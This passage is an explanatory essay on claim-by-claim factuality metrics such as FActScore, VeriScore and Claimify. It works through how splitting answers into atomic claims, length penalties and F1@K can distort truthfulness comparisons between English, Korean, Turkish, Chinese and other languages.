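# How language structure affects claim-by-claim checks of model truthfulness

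## How an answer is split into claims and scored

Claim-by-claim checking measures how much of what a language model writes is true. Models often give answers several paragraphs long that mix true and false statements. The method splits an answer into short statements, looks for evidence on each, and reports the share that the evidence supports. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) call this method "decompose-then-verify" and describe it as the dominant framework for checking long answers.

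Researchers designed the main versions of the method on English text, and some now use them to compare a model's truthfulness in English with its truthfulness in Korean or Swahili. This comparison is fair only if the method splits the same content into a similar number of claims in each language. It may not, because languages differ considerably in what a sentence has to state explicitly.

### One sentence, step by step

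Most later work starts from the method in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). *FActScore* splits an answer into atomic claims (the paper calls them "atomic facts"), short statements that each contain one piece of information a reader can check separately. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit. In the paper's data, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

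Here is a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, lightly reworded from one of the worked examples in the FActScore prompt:

> In 1963 Collins joined the third group of astronauts that NASA selected, and he was the back-up Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7.

A program first splits the answer into sentences. A language model, the extractor, then breaks each sentence into atomic claims, imitating the worked examples in its prompt. One of those examples splits the Collins sentence into eight claims. The table lists these claims, reworded, with a verdict on each based on the historical record.

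| | Extracted claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collins became an astronaut. | supported |
| 2 | Collins joined the third group of astronauts. | supported |
| 3 | Collins joined the third group of selected astronauts. | supported |
| 4 | Collins joined the third group that NASA selected. | supported |
| 5 | Collins joined the third group that NASA selected, in 1963. | supported |
| 6 | He was the Command Module Pilot. | supported, but by a different mission |
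| 7 | He was the back-up Command Module Pilot. | debatable |
| 8 | He was the Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7. | not supported |

Claims 2 to 5 are nested, with each repeating the one before and adding a detail. Claim 8 is worse because it is not in the original sentence. It omits the word "back-up", which turns a statement about a reserve into a statement about the crew. This error is in the example that the extractor is supposed to learn from.

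The next step is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. "He was the Command Module Pilot" has to become something like "Michael Collins, the NASA astronaut, was the Command Module Pilot". The name alone would be ambiguous, because an Irish revolutionary leader was also called Michael Collins. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) treats missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. FActScore has no decontextualisation step. It can do without one because it checks every claim against the Wikipedia page of the person whose biography the model was writing, so "he" almost certainly means that person.

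*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the original code then retrieves evidence and judges each claim. The code searches Wikipedia using the topic and the claim together, puts the five most relevant passages before the claim, and adds the question "True or False?". A second language model, the verifier, answers, and the code counts the "True" answers.

For Collins, claims 1 to 5 hold. Claim 6 is also supported, but only because he was Command Module Pilot on Apollo 11, a flight the sentence does not mention. Claim 8 fails. Claim 7 depends on how strict the verifier is. Collins was the back-up pilot for Gemini 7, but Gemini spacecraft had no command module, so the job title is wrong. A strict verifier would accept six of the eight claims (75%) and a lenient one seven (87.5%), whereas a human editor would mark a single error, the job title.

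### The formula and its assumptions

The final figure is factual precision, the share of extracted claims that the knowledge source supports. The knowledge source is the text against which the verifier checks the claims; for FActScore it was English Wikipedia as of April 2023. Let $y$ be an answer, $A_y$ the list of atomic claims in it, and $C$ the knowledge source. Then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

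where the bracketed term is 1 if $C$ supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts that it answers. Refusals drop out of the average, and nothing in the formula penalises an answer for leaving things out.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is not debatable, every claim carries equal weight, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to satisfying all three. When two annotators labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model had written the text. About 70% of the disagreements that the researchers examined came from claims that were debatable, as claim 7 is.

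Giving every claim equal weight is a strong assumption. "Collins became an astronaut" counts as much as the claim about Gemini 7. The ban on overlap applies to the source, not to the claims, so an extractor can state the same event four times at increasing length, as claims 2 to 5 do, and each restatement counts separately toward the score.

The original study scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI at 71.5%. Those systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores are now only of historical interest. Lage and Ostermann later replaced the extractor and the verifier with open models and rescored ten of the old systems. The new scores correlated with the old at above 0.99 but were much lower. GPT-4, for example, fell from 73.1% to 50.1%. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but the level of the scores depended on which extractor and verifier were used. This is a problem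 for comparisons between languages, because even the same extractor and verifier may behave differently from one language to another.

### What SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify changed

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024), checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that SAFE kept FActScore's extraction prompt nearly unchanged and added two model calls, one to rewrite vague references in each claim and one to discard irrelevant claims. SAFE also introduced a score called F1@K. *HalluLens* (2025) explains that this score adds a measure of recall based on the answer length people prefer.

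Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and ignores advice, opinion and fiction. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with any time, place or other modifiers needed to identify it. The extractor receives up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after, so it can resolve pronouns during extraction.

Claimify, from Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research, removes unverifiable content, then checks for ambiguity, then extracts claims. If a sentence has two readings and the context doesn't show which is right, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. It puts anything it infers from context in brackets, so that a checker can see what the original sentence didn't state.

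By VeriScore's definition, the Collins sentence describes roughly two events, his joining the group and his back-up assignment. That would give two claims instead of the eight in FActScore's example, which could change the share of claims that are supported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5 and combining precision with recall. It calculates precision as FActScore does, dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

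### Where English enters

Language structure first affects claim-by-claim checks through the instructions for extracting claims. VeriScore's prompt instructs the extractor to replace pronouns and definite noun phrases with names, or to expand the noun phrase with an embedded clause or a prepositional phrase, and it allows each claim at most one embedded clause. These rules are sensible for English, but Japanese and Turkish have no definite article and often omit the pronouns that the extractor is supposed to replace.

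The worked examples in these prompts are also in English. FActScore's code matches words to find the examples most similar to the sentence being split, and a Turkish sentence about Collins would share little with any of them beyond the names. The code also limits the extractor's output to 128 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, so claim lists in those languages would presumably be cut off sooner.

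Claimify splits an answer into sentences with a standard tool from the NLTK software library. By default, the tool looks for the Latin full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, but Chinese and Japanese sentences end with a different character. Claimify also merges any sentence of fewer than five characters with the next one. In English this catches fragments such as list numbers, but in Chinese it also catches complete sentences such as "he died", which is three characters and a stop.

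The published error rates for these methods were measured on English text. Min and colleagues tested FActScore on English biographies of 183 people, checked against English Wikipedia. Metropolitansky and Larson used 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on eight kinds of English text, and the annotators preferred VeriScore's claims in 93% of the comparisons. Methods designed for English may still count claims accurately in other languages, since a strong multilingual model may follow an English prompt well on Korean text.

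### Three routes for other languages

If a model has written its biography of Collins in Korean, the extractor and the verifier in the native route also work in Korean. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition on spotting false statements in several languages, extracts claims this way. It prompts the extractor to write each fact in the original language with an English translation. However, the prompt is in English, and the pronouns it lists for the extractor to resolve are "he", "she" and "it".

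The translate-first method translates the Korean answer into English and then treats it like an answer written in English. In *Multi-FAct* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote biographies in nine languages, including German and Bengali, and GPT-3.5 translated the non-English ones for scoring. The effect on the results depends partly on the quality of the translation.

In a third approach, the extractor reads the Korean sentence and writes its claims directly in English, without a separate translation step. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) adapts five English methods in this way, including FActScore, VeriScore and Claimify, so that claims from different languages can be compared in one English list. The drawback is that, without an intermediate translation to inspect, it is hard to tell whether a claim is wrong because the model misread the Korean or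 because it split the sentence badly.

The routes differ in which step has to make a hard decision. If the Korean sentence does not say who joined the astronauts, the translator has to supply a subject in the translate-first route, while the extractor has to do so in the other two.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Factual precision measures truthfulness, meaning whether the claims are true according to the knowledge source. A model is honest if it says what it believes, with the confidence it has, where "believes" is shorthand for the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that learned a wrong launch date from its training data and repeats it is honest but untruthful. If a model gives no date a high probability but states one without hedging, it is not honest, though it is truthful if the date happens to be right.

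The 75% for the Collins sentence therefore does not measure honesty. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may be unsuitable for text containing deliberate or implicit deception, though they had human writing in mind. A test of honesty also needs the model's own confidence, to compare with the verdict. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) comes close to this. It records the probability that a model assigns to an answer being true, in several verifier languages, and separately labels whether the answer is correct, but it judges whole answers rather than atomic claims.

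Claim decomposition can also remove evidence needed to test a model's honesty. VeriScore's prompt excludes hypotheticals, and Claimify discards speculation about what "could" happen. If a model writes that Collins "reportedly" considered another career, the extractor may skip the sentence or drop the hedge and produce a flat assertion, and in either case the model gets no credit for its caution.

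### What counts as one claim

Over-counting means extracting more claims than an answer contains under a stated standard, and under-counting means extracting fewer. Both terms are meaningless without such a standard, and research on English has not settled on one.

Human judgement is an obvious standard for how finely to split an answer. When Min and colleagues had annotators revise the extractor's output, the annotators split 18% of the claims and merged 34%, so they found claims that were too fine more often than claims that were too coarse. Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that there is a natural stopping point. A sentence about plastic-bag bans in California and New York can be divided until it yields the claim that California exists. They ran four extraction methods on their 6,490 sentences, using the same language model for each. VeriScore produced 7,475 claims, Claimify 12,533, SAFE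 24,185 and DnD 29,036.

Magomere and colleagues look for the granularity, or fineness of splitting, at which the verifier's verdicts are most accurate. In their tests, FActScore's prompt averaged 22.92 claims per input, which they call over-decomposition, and a rival system averaged 1.66, which was too few. Their own extractor averaged 8.14. The number of claims also depends on how an atomic claim is defined. Under the definition in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025), a statement that Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist can count as one atomic claim if the source presents it as a single unit. FActScore's prompt makes a separate claim of each profession in a similar list.

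A comparison between two languages requires that the same content yield the same claims in both. It doesn't require a true count, so it doesn't matter whether the content is split into two claims or eight. Three short examples about Collins show why consistent splitting may be hard to achieve.

A Japanese biography of Collins might say *1963-nen ni uchūhikōshi ni natta*, word for word "in 1963 astronaut became". This is a complete, ordinary sentence in Japanese, although it has no subject. To write a claim that stands alone, the extractor has to find Collins's name elsewhere in the text.

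In Turkish, *Collins astronot oldu* means "Collins became an astronaut". Using *olmuş* instead of *oldu* describes the same event but signals that the writer heard about it or inferred it. Such a marker is called an evidential. The evidential might belong inside the claim or in a second claim about the source of the information, or the extractor might drop it.

NASA turned Collins down when he first applied, in 1962. Turkish can express the rejection in one word, *seçilememişti*, "he had not managed to get selected". The root means "choose", and the suffixes add the passive, ability, negation, completion and past time. An extractor has seven words to divide in the English translation but only one in the Turkish.

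## How a different claim count changes the score

If an extractor finds seven claims in an English sentence and three in its Turkish equivalent, the two factual precision scores can still be the same. Precision is the share of claims that are true, so multiplying the number of true claims and the total by the same factor doesn't change it. A miscount changes the score when it affects true and false claims in different proportions, or when the scoring formula uses the count itself.

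### When the count cancels out

Suppose an answer makes $N$ statements. Statement $i$ is either true ($t_i = 1$) or false ($t_i = 0$), and the extractor splits it into $s_i$ claims. Assume for now that every piece of a true statement is true and every piece of a false statement is false. Factual precision is then

$$P = \frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $N$ turns the sums into averages, so $P = \overline{st}\,/\,\bar{s}$, where a bar marks an average. The covariance of $s$ and $t$, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is $\overline{st} - \bar{s}\,\bar{t}$. Substituting this gives

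$$P = \bar{t} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,t)}{\bar{s}}$$

The first term is the share of statements that are true. The second is the distortion from splitting statements into claims. It is zero when true and false statements yield the same average number of claims, whatever that number is.

Take an invented answer with five statements, four of them true:

| How the extractor splits the answer | True claims | All claims | Precision |
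|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per statement | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Two claims per statement | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Two claims per true statement, one for the false one | 8 | 9 | 0.89 |
| One claim per true statement, three for the false one | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the average number of claims is 1.4 and the covariance is −0.32. The distortion is therefore −0.32/1.4, or −0.23, which lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.57.

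Because $t$ has only two values, the formula can also be written in terms of odds. Let $s_T$ be the average number of claims per true statement and $s_F$ the average per false statement. Then

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\bar{t}}{1-\bar{t}} \times \frac{s_T}{s_F}$$

If each true statement yields 10% more claims than each false one, a model whose statements are 50% true scores 52.4%, one at 80% scores 81.5%, and one at 95% scores 95.4%. The distortion is largest for a model that is wrong about half the time. For a model at 80% to score 75%, the extractor would have to find a third more claims in each false statement than in each true one.

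In a comparison between languages, the ratio $s_T/s_F$ matters more than the total number of claims. If an extractor finds half as many true claims and half as many false claims in Korean as in English, precision does not change.

The score also depends on how claims are averaged. FActScore averages over answers, so only the covariance within an answer can distort it. A study that pools the claims from all answers gives more weight to answers with more claims. If those answers are also less accurate, this weighting lowers the pooled score, regardless of how the extractor treats individual statements.

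### Why true and false statements may split differently

A false statement is usually partly true, because many errors are one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence. Suppose a model writes that Collins joined the third group of astronauts in 1965, when he actually joined in 1963. If the sentence counts as one claim, it scores 0. Splitting it the way FActScore's worked example does gives five claims, and the four that omit the year are true, so the sentence scores 0.80.

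The covariance formula still works in such cases if $t_i$ is the share of a statement's pieces that are true. But $t_i$ then also depends on how the extractor splits the statement, and finer splitting tends to raise it. An extractor can therefore change the score even if it splits every statement into the same number of pieces.

Nested claims also affect the score, because an error counts once for every claim that repeats it. If Collins had never been an astronaut, that one error would make all five claims false, while the error about the year makes only one false.

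Some claims are very easy to get right. One example in FActScore's prompt describes a producer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. Three of its ten claims are that Nelson is an artist, that McGraw is an artist and that Swift is an artist. A model that invented all three collaborations would still get credit for these three claims, because it named real artists.

Min and colleagues addressed this problem in the original study by letting human annotators mark a claim "irrelevant" if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim. In one example, a model wrote a sentence listing three television programmes in which the singer Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared. The sentence produced eight claims. Four were supported, two about her appearances were unsupported, and two were irrelevant because they only said that those programmes were television shows.

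That sentence scores 0.50 if the last two claims count as unsupported, 0.67 if they are dropped, and 0.75 if a verifier marks them as true. The published human scores appear to count such claims as unsupported, since ChatGPT's 58.3% equals the supported share divided by the combined share of everything except refusals. The automatic verifier labels claims only as true or false, and it would presumably use a programme's Wikipedia page to mark the claim that the programme is a television show as true.

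### Scores that use the count itself

Miscounting supported and unsupported claims by the same proportion doesn't change precision, but the error doesn't cancel out under two common adjustments designed to stop models from scoring well by saying very little.

The first is FActScore's length penalty. According to the software's documentation (Min, 2023), it lowers the score of any answer with fewer than $\gamma$ claims, where $\gamma$ is 10 by default, or roughly two sentences. Min adds that this usually doesn't change the ranking of systems unless some of them always write very short answers. The penalty is not in the original paper, in which Min and colleagues instead recommend reporting the average number of claims and the share of refusals next to the score.

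In its usual form, the penalty multiplies the precision of an answer with $n$ claims by

$$\exp\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{n}\right) \quad \text{if } n < \gamma$$

and by 1 otherwise. With $\gamma = 10$, eight claims give a multiplier of 0.78, six give 0.51 and four give 0.22. Suppose a two-sentence answer is entirely true, and the extractor finds ten claims in the English version but six in the Turkish. The English answer scores 1.00 and the Turkish one 0.51.

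*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) prints the penalty differently, as $\exp((1-\gamma)/n)$, also with $\gamma = 10$. The bracket looks misplaced. The usual multiplier rises smoothly to 1 at ten claims. The printed one is much harsher, at 0.22 for six claims, 0.32 for eight and 0.41 for ten, and then jumps to 1 at eleven. If the study's code followed the printed formula, languages whose answers were short or split into few claims lost far more of their score than FActScore's designers intended.

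Setting $\gamma$ to 0 turns off the penalty, and the program also returns the unpenalised score, as the example on its PyPI page shows. The published FActScore results are unpenalised too, since the documentation's script for reproducing them averages the verdicts. A researcher who runs the package with its default settings on short answers is therefore computing a slightly different metric from the published one.

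The second adjustment, SAFE's F1@K, depends on the claim count for answers of any ordinary length. It adds recall, meaning how much of the desired information an answer contains. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, recall is hard to measure because usually nobody can list every claim an ideal long answer should include. SAFE replaces that list with $K$, the number of supported claims at which an answer counts as complete. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out the same definitions, so the measure is still current.

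If $S$ of an answer's $n$ claims are supported, precision is $S/n$ and recall is $S/K$, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if no claim is supported. Below the cap it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n + K}$$

With $K = 64$, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 80/114, or 0.70, while one with 28 supported out of 35 scores 56/99, or 0.57. Precision is 0.80 in both cases. If these are the same answer in two languages, and the extractor only merged more of the content in the second, the entire difference in score is an artefact. Near these values, a 10% rise in the claim count at constant precision raises the score by about 5%.

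The effect on the score depends largely on how a study sets $K$. For each type of text, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that their extractor found across all the models' answers. If a study does this separately for each language, and the extractor finds half as many claims in one of them, then $S$, $n$ and $K$ all halve and the score doesn't change. If the study instead uses the English $K$ for every language, that language's score falls.

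A separate $K$ for each language can hide real differences between languages, however. If models say less in Swahili than in English, the Swahili $K$ falls too, and the shortfall disappears from the score. It is impossible to tell from the counts alone whether an answer has few claims because it says little or because the extractor split it coarsely. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* avoids this problem in a task where the prompt lists the claims the answer must contain and recall measures how many of them appear, but few tests of truthfulness include such a list.

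### Changing only the splitting method

Experiments on English show how scores change in practice. The rescoring by Lage and Ostermann is suggestive but hard to interpret, because they replaced the extractor and the verifier together. When their new verifier, Gemma, judged claims that humans had corrected, it gave ChatGPT 60.0%, close to the human score of 58.3%. With claims from their new extractor, on biographies of different people, ChatGPT scored only 46.5%. The extractor may therefore have caused much of the drop.

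In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test. They took 500 biographies written by each of twelve models from 2022 and 2023 and varied only how they split the text into claims. They used the same verifier for every split, a small Llama model with retrieval.

One of the methods, which the researchers devised themselves, starts from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is either a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. It adds the idea that events are individuals too, which comes from a theory of meaning called neo-Davidsonian semantics. The method splits "Collins joined the group in 1963" into the statements that there was a joining, that Collins did it, that the group was what he joined, and that it happened in 1963. The researchers split FActScore's 21 example sentences this way by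 hand and gave the results to the extractor as its new worked examples.

The table gives the averages over the twelve models. The third column is the share of claims that the original sentence supports, which measures whether the extractor invented anything.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Faithful to the sentence | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
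| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples with another instruction | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| PredPatt, which applies rules to a grammatical analysis | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |
| Russellian and neo-Davidsonian examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |

The first and last rows illustrate the covariance formula. One method finds more than twice as many claims as the other, but the average score is the same. The score changes only if the additional claims have a different mix of true and false from the rest. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) therefore goes too far in stating that splitting a text into different numbers of claims will produce different scores.

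Although the averages are equal, individual models' scores change with the prompt. GPT-4 scores 54.8% with the WiCE prompt and 51.1% with the Russellian examples, while Alpaca 13B, a small open model, rises from 35.1% to 38.9%. This shrinks GPT-4's lead from almost 20 points to 12. Part of the reason may be the length penalty, which Wanner and colleagues' remarks suggest was switched on. Alpaca 13B wrote short biographies, and the WiCE prompt yielded an average of only 10.6 claims per biography, so many biographies must have had fewer than ten. Scores for two languages could diverge in the same way if one language had consistently shorter claim lists.

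PredPatt finds almost exactly as many claims as FActScore's prompt but gives a score 11 points lower. Its rules generate claims the original text doesn't make, such as "Rights are civil" from the phrase "civil rights", and Wikipedia doesn't support them. PredPatt also changes the ranking of the models, with GPT-4 falling from first place to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. Equal claim counts in two languages therefore wouldn't prove that the scores are comparable.

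Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every claim that the original sentence doesn't support. In FActScore's example, this filter would remove the false claim that Collins was Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7. But it is only a partial fix, since it raised PredPatt's score only to 27.6%.

Rewording the instruction while keeping the same worked examples barely changed the number of claims, but new examples raised it by a third. An extractor given English examples may therefore copy their level of detail when it splits Korean sentences, which don't readily divide that way. Wanner and colleagues tested only English and say they don't know whether their results hold in other languages.

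They prefer the Russellian method because it yields the most claims that are faithful to the original sentence, 42.3 per biography. Huang objects that an extractor could do well on this measure by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly. Huang proposes grouping claims that imply one another and measuring how evenly the claims are spread across the groups. FActScore's eight claims about Collins would form roughly two groups, in line with the two events counted under VeriScore's definition.

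### Granularity and the verifier

The verifier's accuracy, treated so far as fixed, depends on how much information each claim contains. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information in it. A claim with one piece has atomicity 0, one with two has 1, and one with four has 2. They took human-checked claims from the FActScore data and repeatedly merged them in pairs to make claims with up to sixteen pieces. They also split them into claims with almost no information, such as a statement that a book exists.

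The verifiers tested were most confident at different claim sizes, with confidence measured as the gap between the probabilities they gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one piece of information, an older Llama 7B about claims with two, and a fine-tuned T5 model about claims with four. Confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy.

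This undermines the idea of a neutral claim size. If an extractor produces coarser claims in Turkish than in English, the same verifier may receive claims near the size it handles best in one language but not in the other. It would then make different errors on identical content.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is a small program that learns from the verifier's confidence when to stop splitting claims. On text by PerplexityAI, it raised accuracy by 0.12 on average for claims of two or four pieces. The results were worse on text by ChatGPT. Compared with FActScore's prompt, the program raised confidence from 0.62 to 0.64 for four-piece claims checked against retrieved evidence, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Training a splitter to raise the verifier's confidence can therefore make the verifier less accurate. The verifiers tested are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may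 be less sensitive to the size of a claim.

### Granularity and context

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a more recent study, uses much stronger models and still finds no agreed claim count. It starts from the problem that small claims make it possible to locate an error but lose the conditions under which they are true. Its example is a text saying that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments.

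VeriScore turns this text into two claims, one for each sentence. RefChecker, which writes claims as triples of subject, relation and object, produces four. TriQua also uses triples but attaches conditions such as the year to them as "qualifiers". It counts each triple and each qualifier as one unit, which also gives four units.

Suppose only the year is wrong. VeriScore's whole population claim fails, so its score is 0.50, while RefChecker and TriQua each lose one unit in four and score 0.75. If the population figure is wrong instead, VeriScore still scores 0.50 and TriQua 0.75, but RefChecker repeats the figure in three of its four triples. A strict verifier would reject all three, and RefChecker's score would be 0.25, a third of TriQua's, even though both methods have the same claim count.

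How much the methods disagree also depends on the kind of text. Each method used the same model, Qwen3.5-397B, to split text into claims. On ChatGPT's biographies, RefChecker found 3,253 claims, VeriScore 3,567 and TriQua 3,565, all within about 10% of one another. On 200 GPT-4 answers about more varied and abstract topics, RefChecker found 5,198, VeriScore 10,686 and TriQua 10,032 (15,216 if each qualifier counts separately). Biographies, the usual material for these tests, may therefore make claim counts look more stable than they are.

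Liu and colleagues compared the methods' precision scores with human scores for 157 biographies. With Qwen3.5-397B, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, against 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. Counting a triple and its qualifiers as one claim raised TriQua's average error to 9.2 points, and counting repeated units separately raised it to 8.5. These differences are modest. The human scores also come from the FActScore data, where annotators counted small atomic claims, so methods that count small units have an advantage.

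For short claims, not splitting worked best. On a set of difficult claims with evidence supplied, Qwen3.5-397B reached an F1 score of 86.2% when it judged each claim whole and 85.9% with TriQua. The gap was wider with a smaller Qwen model, at 87.6% against 83.5%. Splitting makes the test stricter because one rejected piece is enough to reject the whole claim.

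## Claim counts for the same sentences in different languages

Researchers could test directly whether languages yield different claim counts by translating one set of sentences and having people list every claim in each version. The closest thing to this test is BenchIE, a benchmark from open information extraction, an older field whose programs turn sentences into subject-relation-object triples such as (Collins; joined; the third group). BenchIE's annotators tried to list every fact in the same 300 sentences in English, German and Chinese.

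### Three hundred sentences in three languages

*AnnIE* (Friedrich, Gashteovski et al., 2021) describes how two experts annotated the English sentences separately, then discussed their differences and merged their lists. For each other language, one native speaker translated the sentences and listed the facts. The annotators counted only facts that a verb expresses and could use only words that appear in the sentence.

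| | English | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in 300 sentences | 1,350 | 1,086 | 994 |
| Facts per sentence | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Difference from English | | −20% | −26% |

Each fact in these totals is a "fact synset", a group of triples that express the same fact in different words. For "Collins joined the third group of astronauts", an annotator might write (Collins; joined; [the] [third] group [of astronauts]), where brackets mark optional words. The three optional parts allow 2³ = 8 variants, all in one synset, so they count as one fact.

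Variant counts differ far more between languages than fact counts do. English has 136,357 variants, or 101 per fact, and Chinese has 5,318, or about five per fact, mainly because Chinese has no articles. Each optional word doubles the number of variants, so averaging about four fewer optional words per triple would produce a gap this large. Counting variants instead of facts would make English sentences appear to contain 26 times as much information.

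BenchIE facts differ somewhat from atomic claims. If a sentence mentions "Prof. Michael Jordan", the annotators don't record that he is a professor, because no verb expresses this, whereas FActScore's extractor probably would. The rules also put a statement and its attribution in the same synset. If a sentence says that conspiracy theorists say Barack Obama was born in Kenya, the claim about his birth and the claim that they said it count as one fact, although only the second is true. BenchIE's totals are therefore evidence of how finely people divide sentences, but they don't predict how many claims a fact-checking program would extract.

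### Grammar, rules or translation

Chinese grammar, the annotation rules and the translations could each have contributed to the 26% shortfall. One sentence that Friedrich and colleagues print in six languages helps to separate them. It describes a man (evidently Edmund Barton) who was the first Prime Minister of Australia and became a founding justice of the High Court of Australia. The English annotators found five facts:

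1. He served as Prime Minister.
2. He served as Prime Minister of Australia.
3. He became a justice.
4. He became a justice of the High Court.
5. He became a justice of the High Court of Australia.

The German, Galician, Japanese and Arabic versions also have five facts each. The Chinese version has two, one for each verb.

This difference follows from a rule in the Chinese guidelines. Friedrich and colleagues reason that Chinese expresses "Prime Minister of Australia" as "Australia's Prime Minister", so an annotator cannot split it into a relation ending in "Prime Minister of" and an object "Australia". The Chinese annotator therefore recorded one fact where the English annotators recorded two. The gap is 356 facts in 300 sentences, so a little over one such phrase per sentence would explain all of it.

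Chinese grammar prompted this rule but didn't require it. Japanese also puts "Australia" before "Prime Minister", but the Japanese annotator recorded the second fact by moving "Australia" into the object slot. A language model that writes claims as full sentences has even more freedom, because "He served as prime minister" and "He served as prime minister of Australia" are both ordinary sentences in Chinese. This part of the shortfall comes from fitting Chinese into triples and needn't recur when a language model splits sentences into claims.

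German has articles and puts "of Australia" after the noun, as English does, yet its total is 20% below the English one. The number of annotators may be part of the reason, since two people who pool their lists would probably find more facts than one person working alone. German and Chinese each had a single annotator, and the Chinese total is only 8% below the German one. Two individuals could easily differ by that much.

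The English total isn't a firm baseline either. *BenchIEFL* (Lamarche and Langlais, 2024) inspected 50 of the English sentences and found that 26 lacked at least one fact that the researchers thought belonged there. In 28 sentences, two facts counted as separate each had a version that expressed the same information. If every such sentence in the full set had one redundant fact, the English total would be too high by about 170, or nearly half the gap with Chinese. Adding the missing facts would raise the total by a similar amount.

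Lamarche then re-annotated all 300 English sentences under new rules that required splitting facts as far as possible and allowed simple inferences. Under these rules, a sentence about someone who has written newspaper and magazine opinion pieces yields four facts: that he has written pieces, opinion pieces, newspaper pieces and magazine pieces. The total rose from 1,354 under the old rules to 1,798. The old rules gave 25% fewer facts than the new ones, almost exactly the percentage by which Chinese fell short of English. Some of this difference may reflect Lamarche's personal judgement. Two other specialists checked samples of the new annotations for facts that could be split further. One found such facts in 3 sentences and the other in 16.

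The effect of translation is harder to estimate. If a translator turns a verb into a noun, a count based on verbs includes one fewer fact, and the reverse change adds one. All the sentences were first written in English, and translators often keep the structure of the original, so text originally written in Chinese might differ from English more than these translations do.

The 26% gap is therefore no larger than the effect of changing the rules within English, and at least one Chinese rule lowers the count. Grammar may account for some of the gap, but how much can't be determined from the data. Measuring its share would require several annotators for each language, working under rules that don't depend on word order.

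### Extractors trained only on English

Friedrich and colleagues also had native speakers annotate all 300 sentences in Galician and Japanese and the first 100 in Arabic. They don't give the total number of facts for these languages, but they report how well the program Multi2OIE finds them. Multi2OIE was trained only on English examples and uses a multilingual language model to handle other languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.13 in Chinese, 0.09 in Galician, 0.05 in Arabic, 0.04 in German and 0.00 in Japanese. The English systems in the study scored between 0.13 and 0.34.

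Precision and recall also show how many facts a program extracts. In BenchIE's scoring, a true positive (TP) is an annotated fact that the program finds, a false positive (FP) is an extraction that matches no fact, and a false negative (FN) is a fact that the program misses. Dividing recall by precision gives

$$\frac{R}{P} = \frac{TP/(TP+FN)}{TP/(TP+FP)} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN}$$

The numerator of the last fraction is the program's count, excluding repeats of a correct fact, and the denominator is the annotators' count. The table applies this calculation to MILIE, a later program that Kotnis, Gashteovski and colleagues (2021) also trained only on English. The table uses the version of MILIE without grammatical tags, the only version they tested in all five languages.

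| Language | Precision | Recall | Extractions per annotated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.1% | 23.4% | 0.75 |
| Chinese | 19.8% | 18.7% | 0.94 |
| Galician | 16.6% | 11.9% | 0.72 |
| German | 11.3% | 6.7% | 0.59 |
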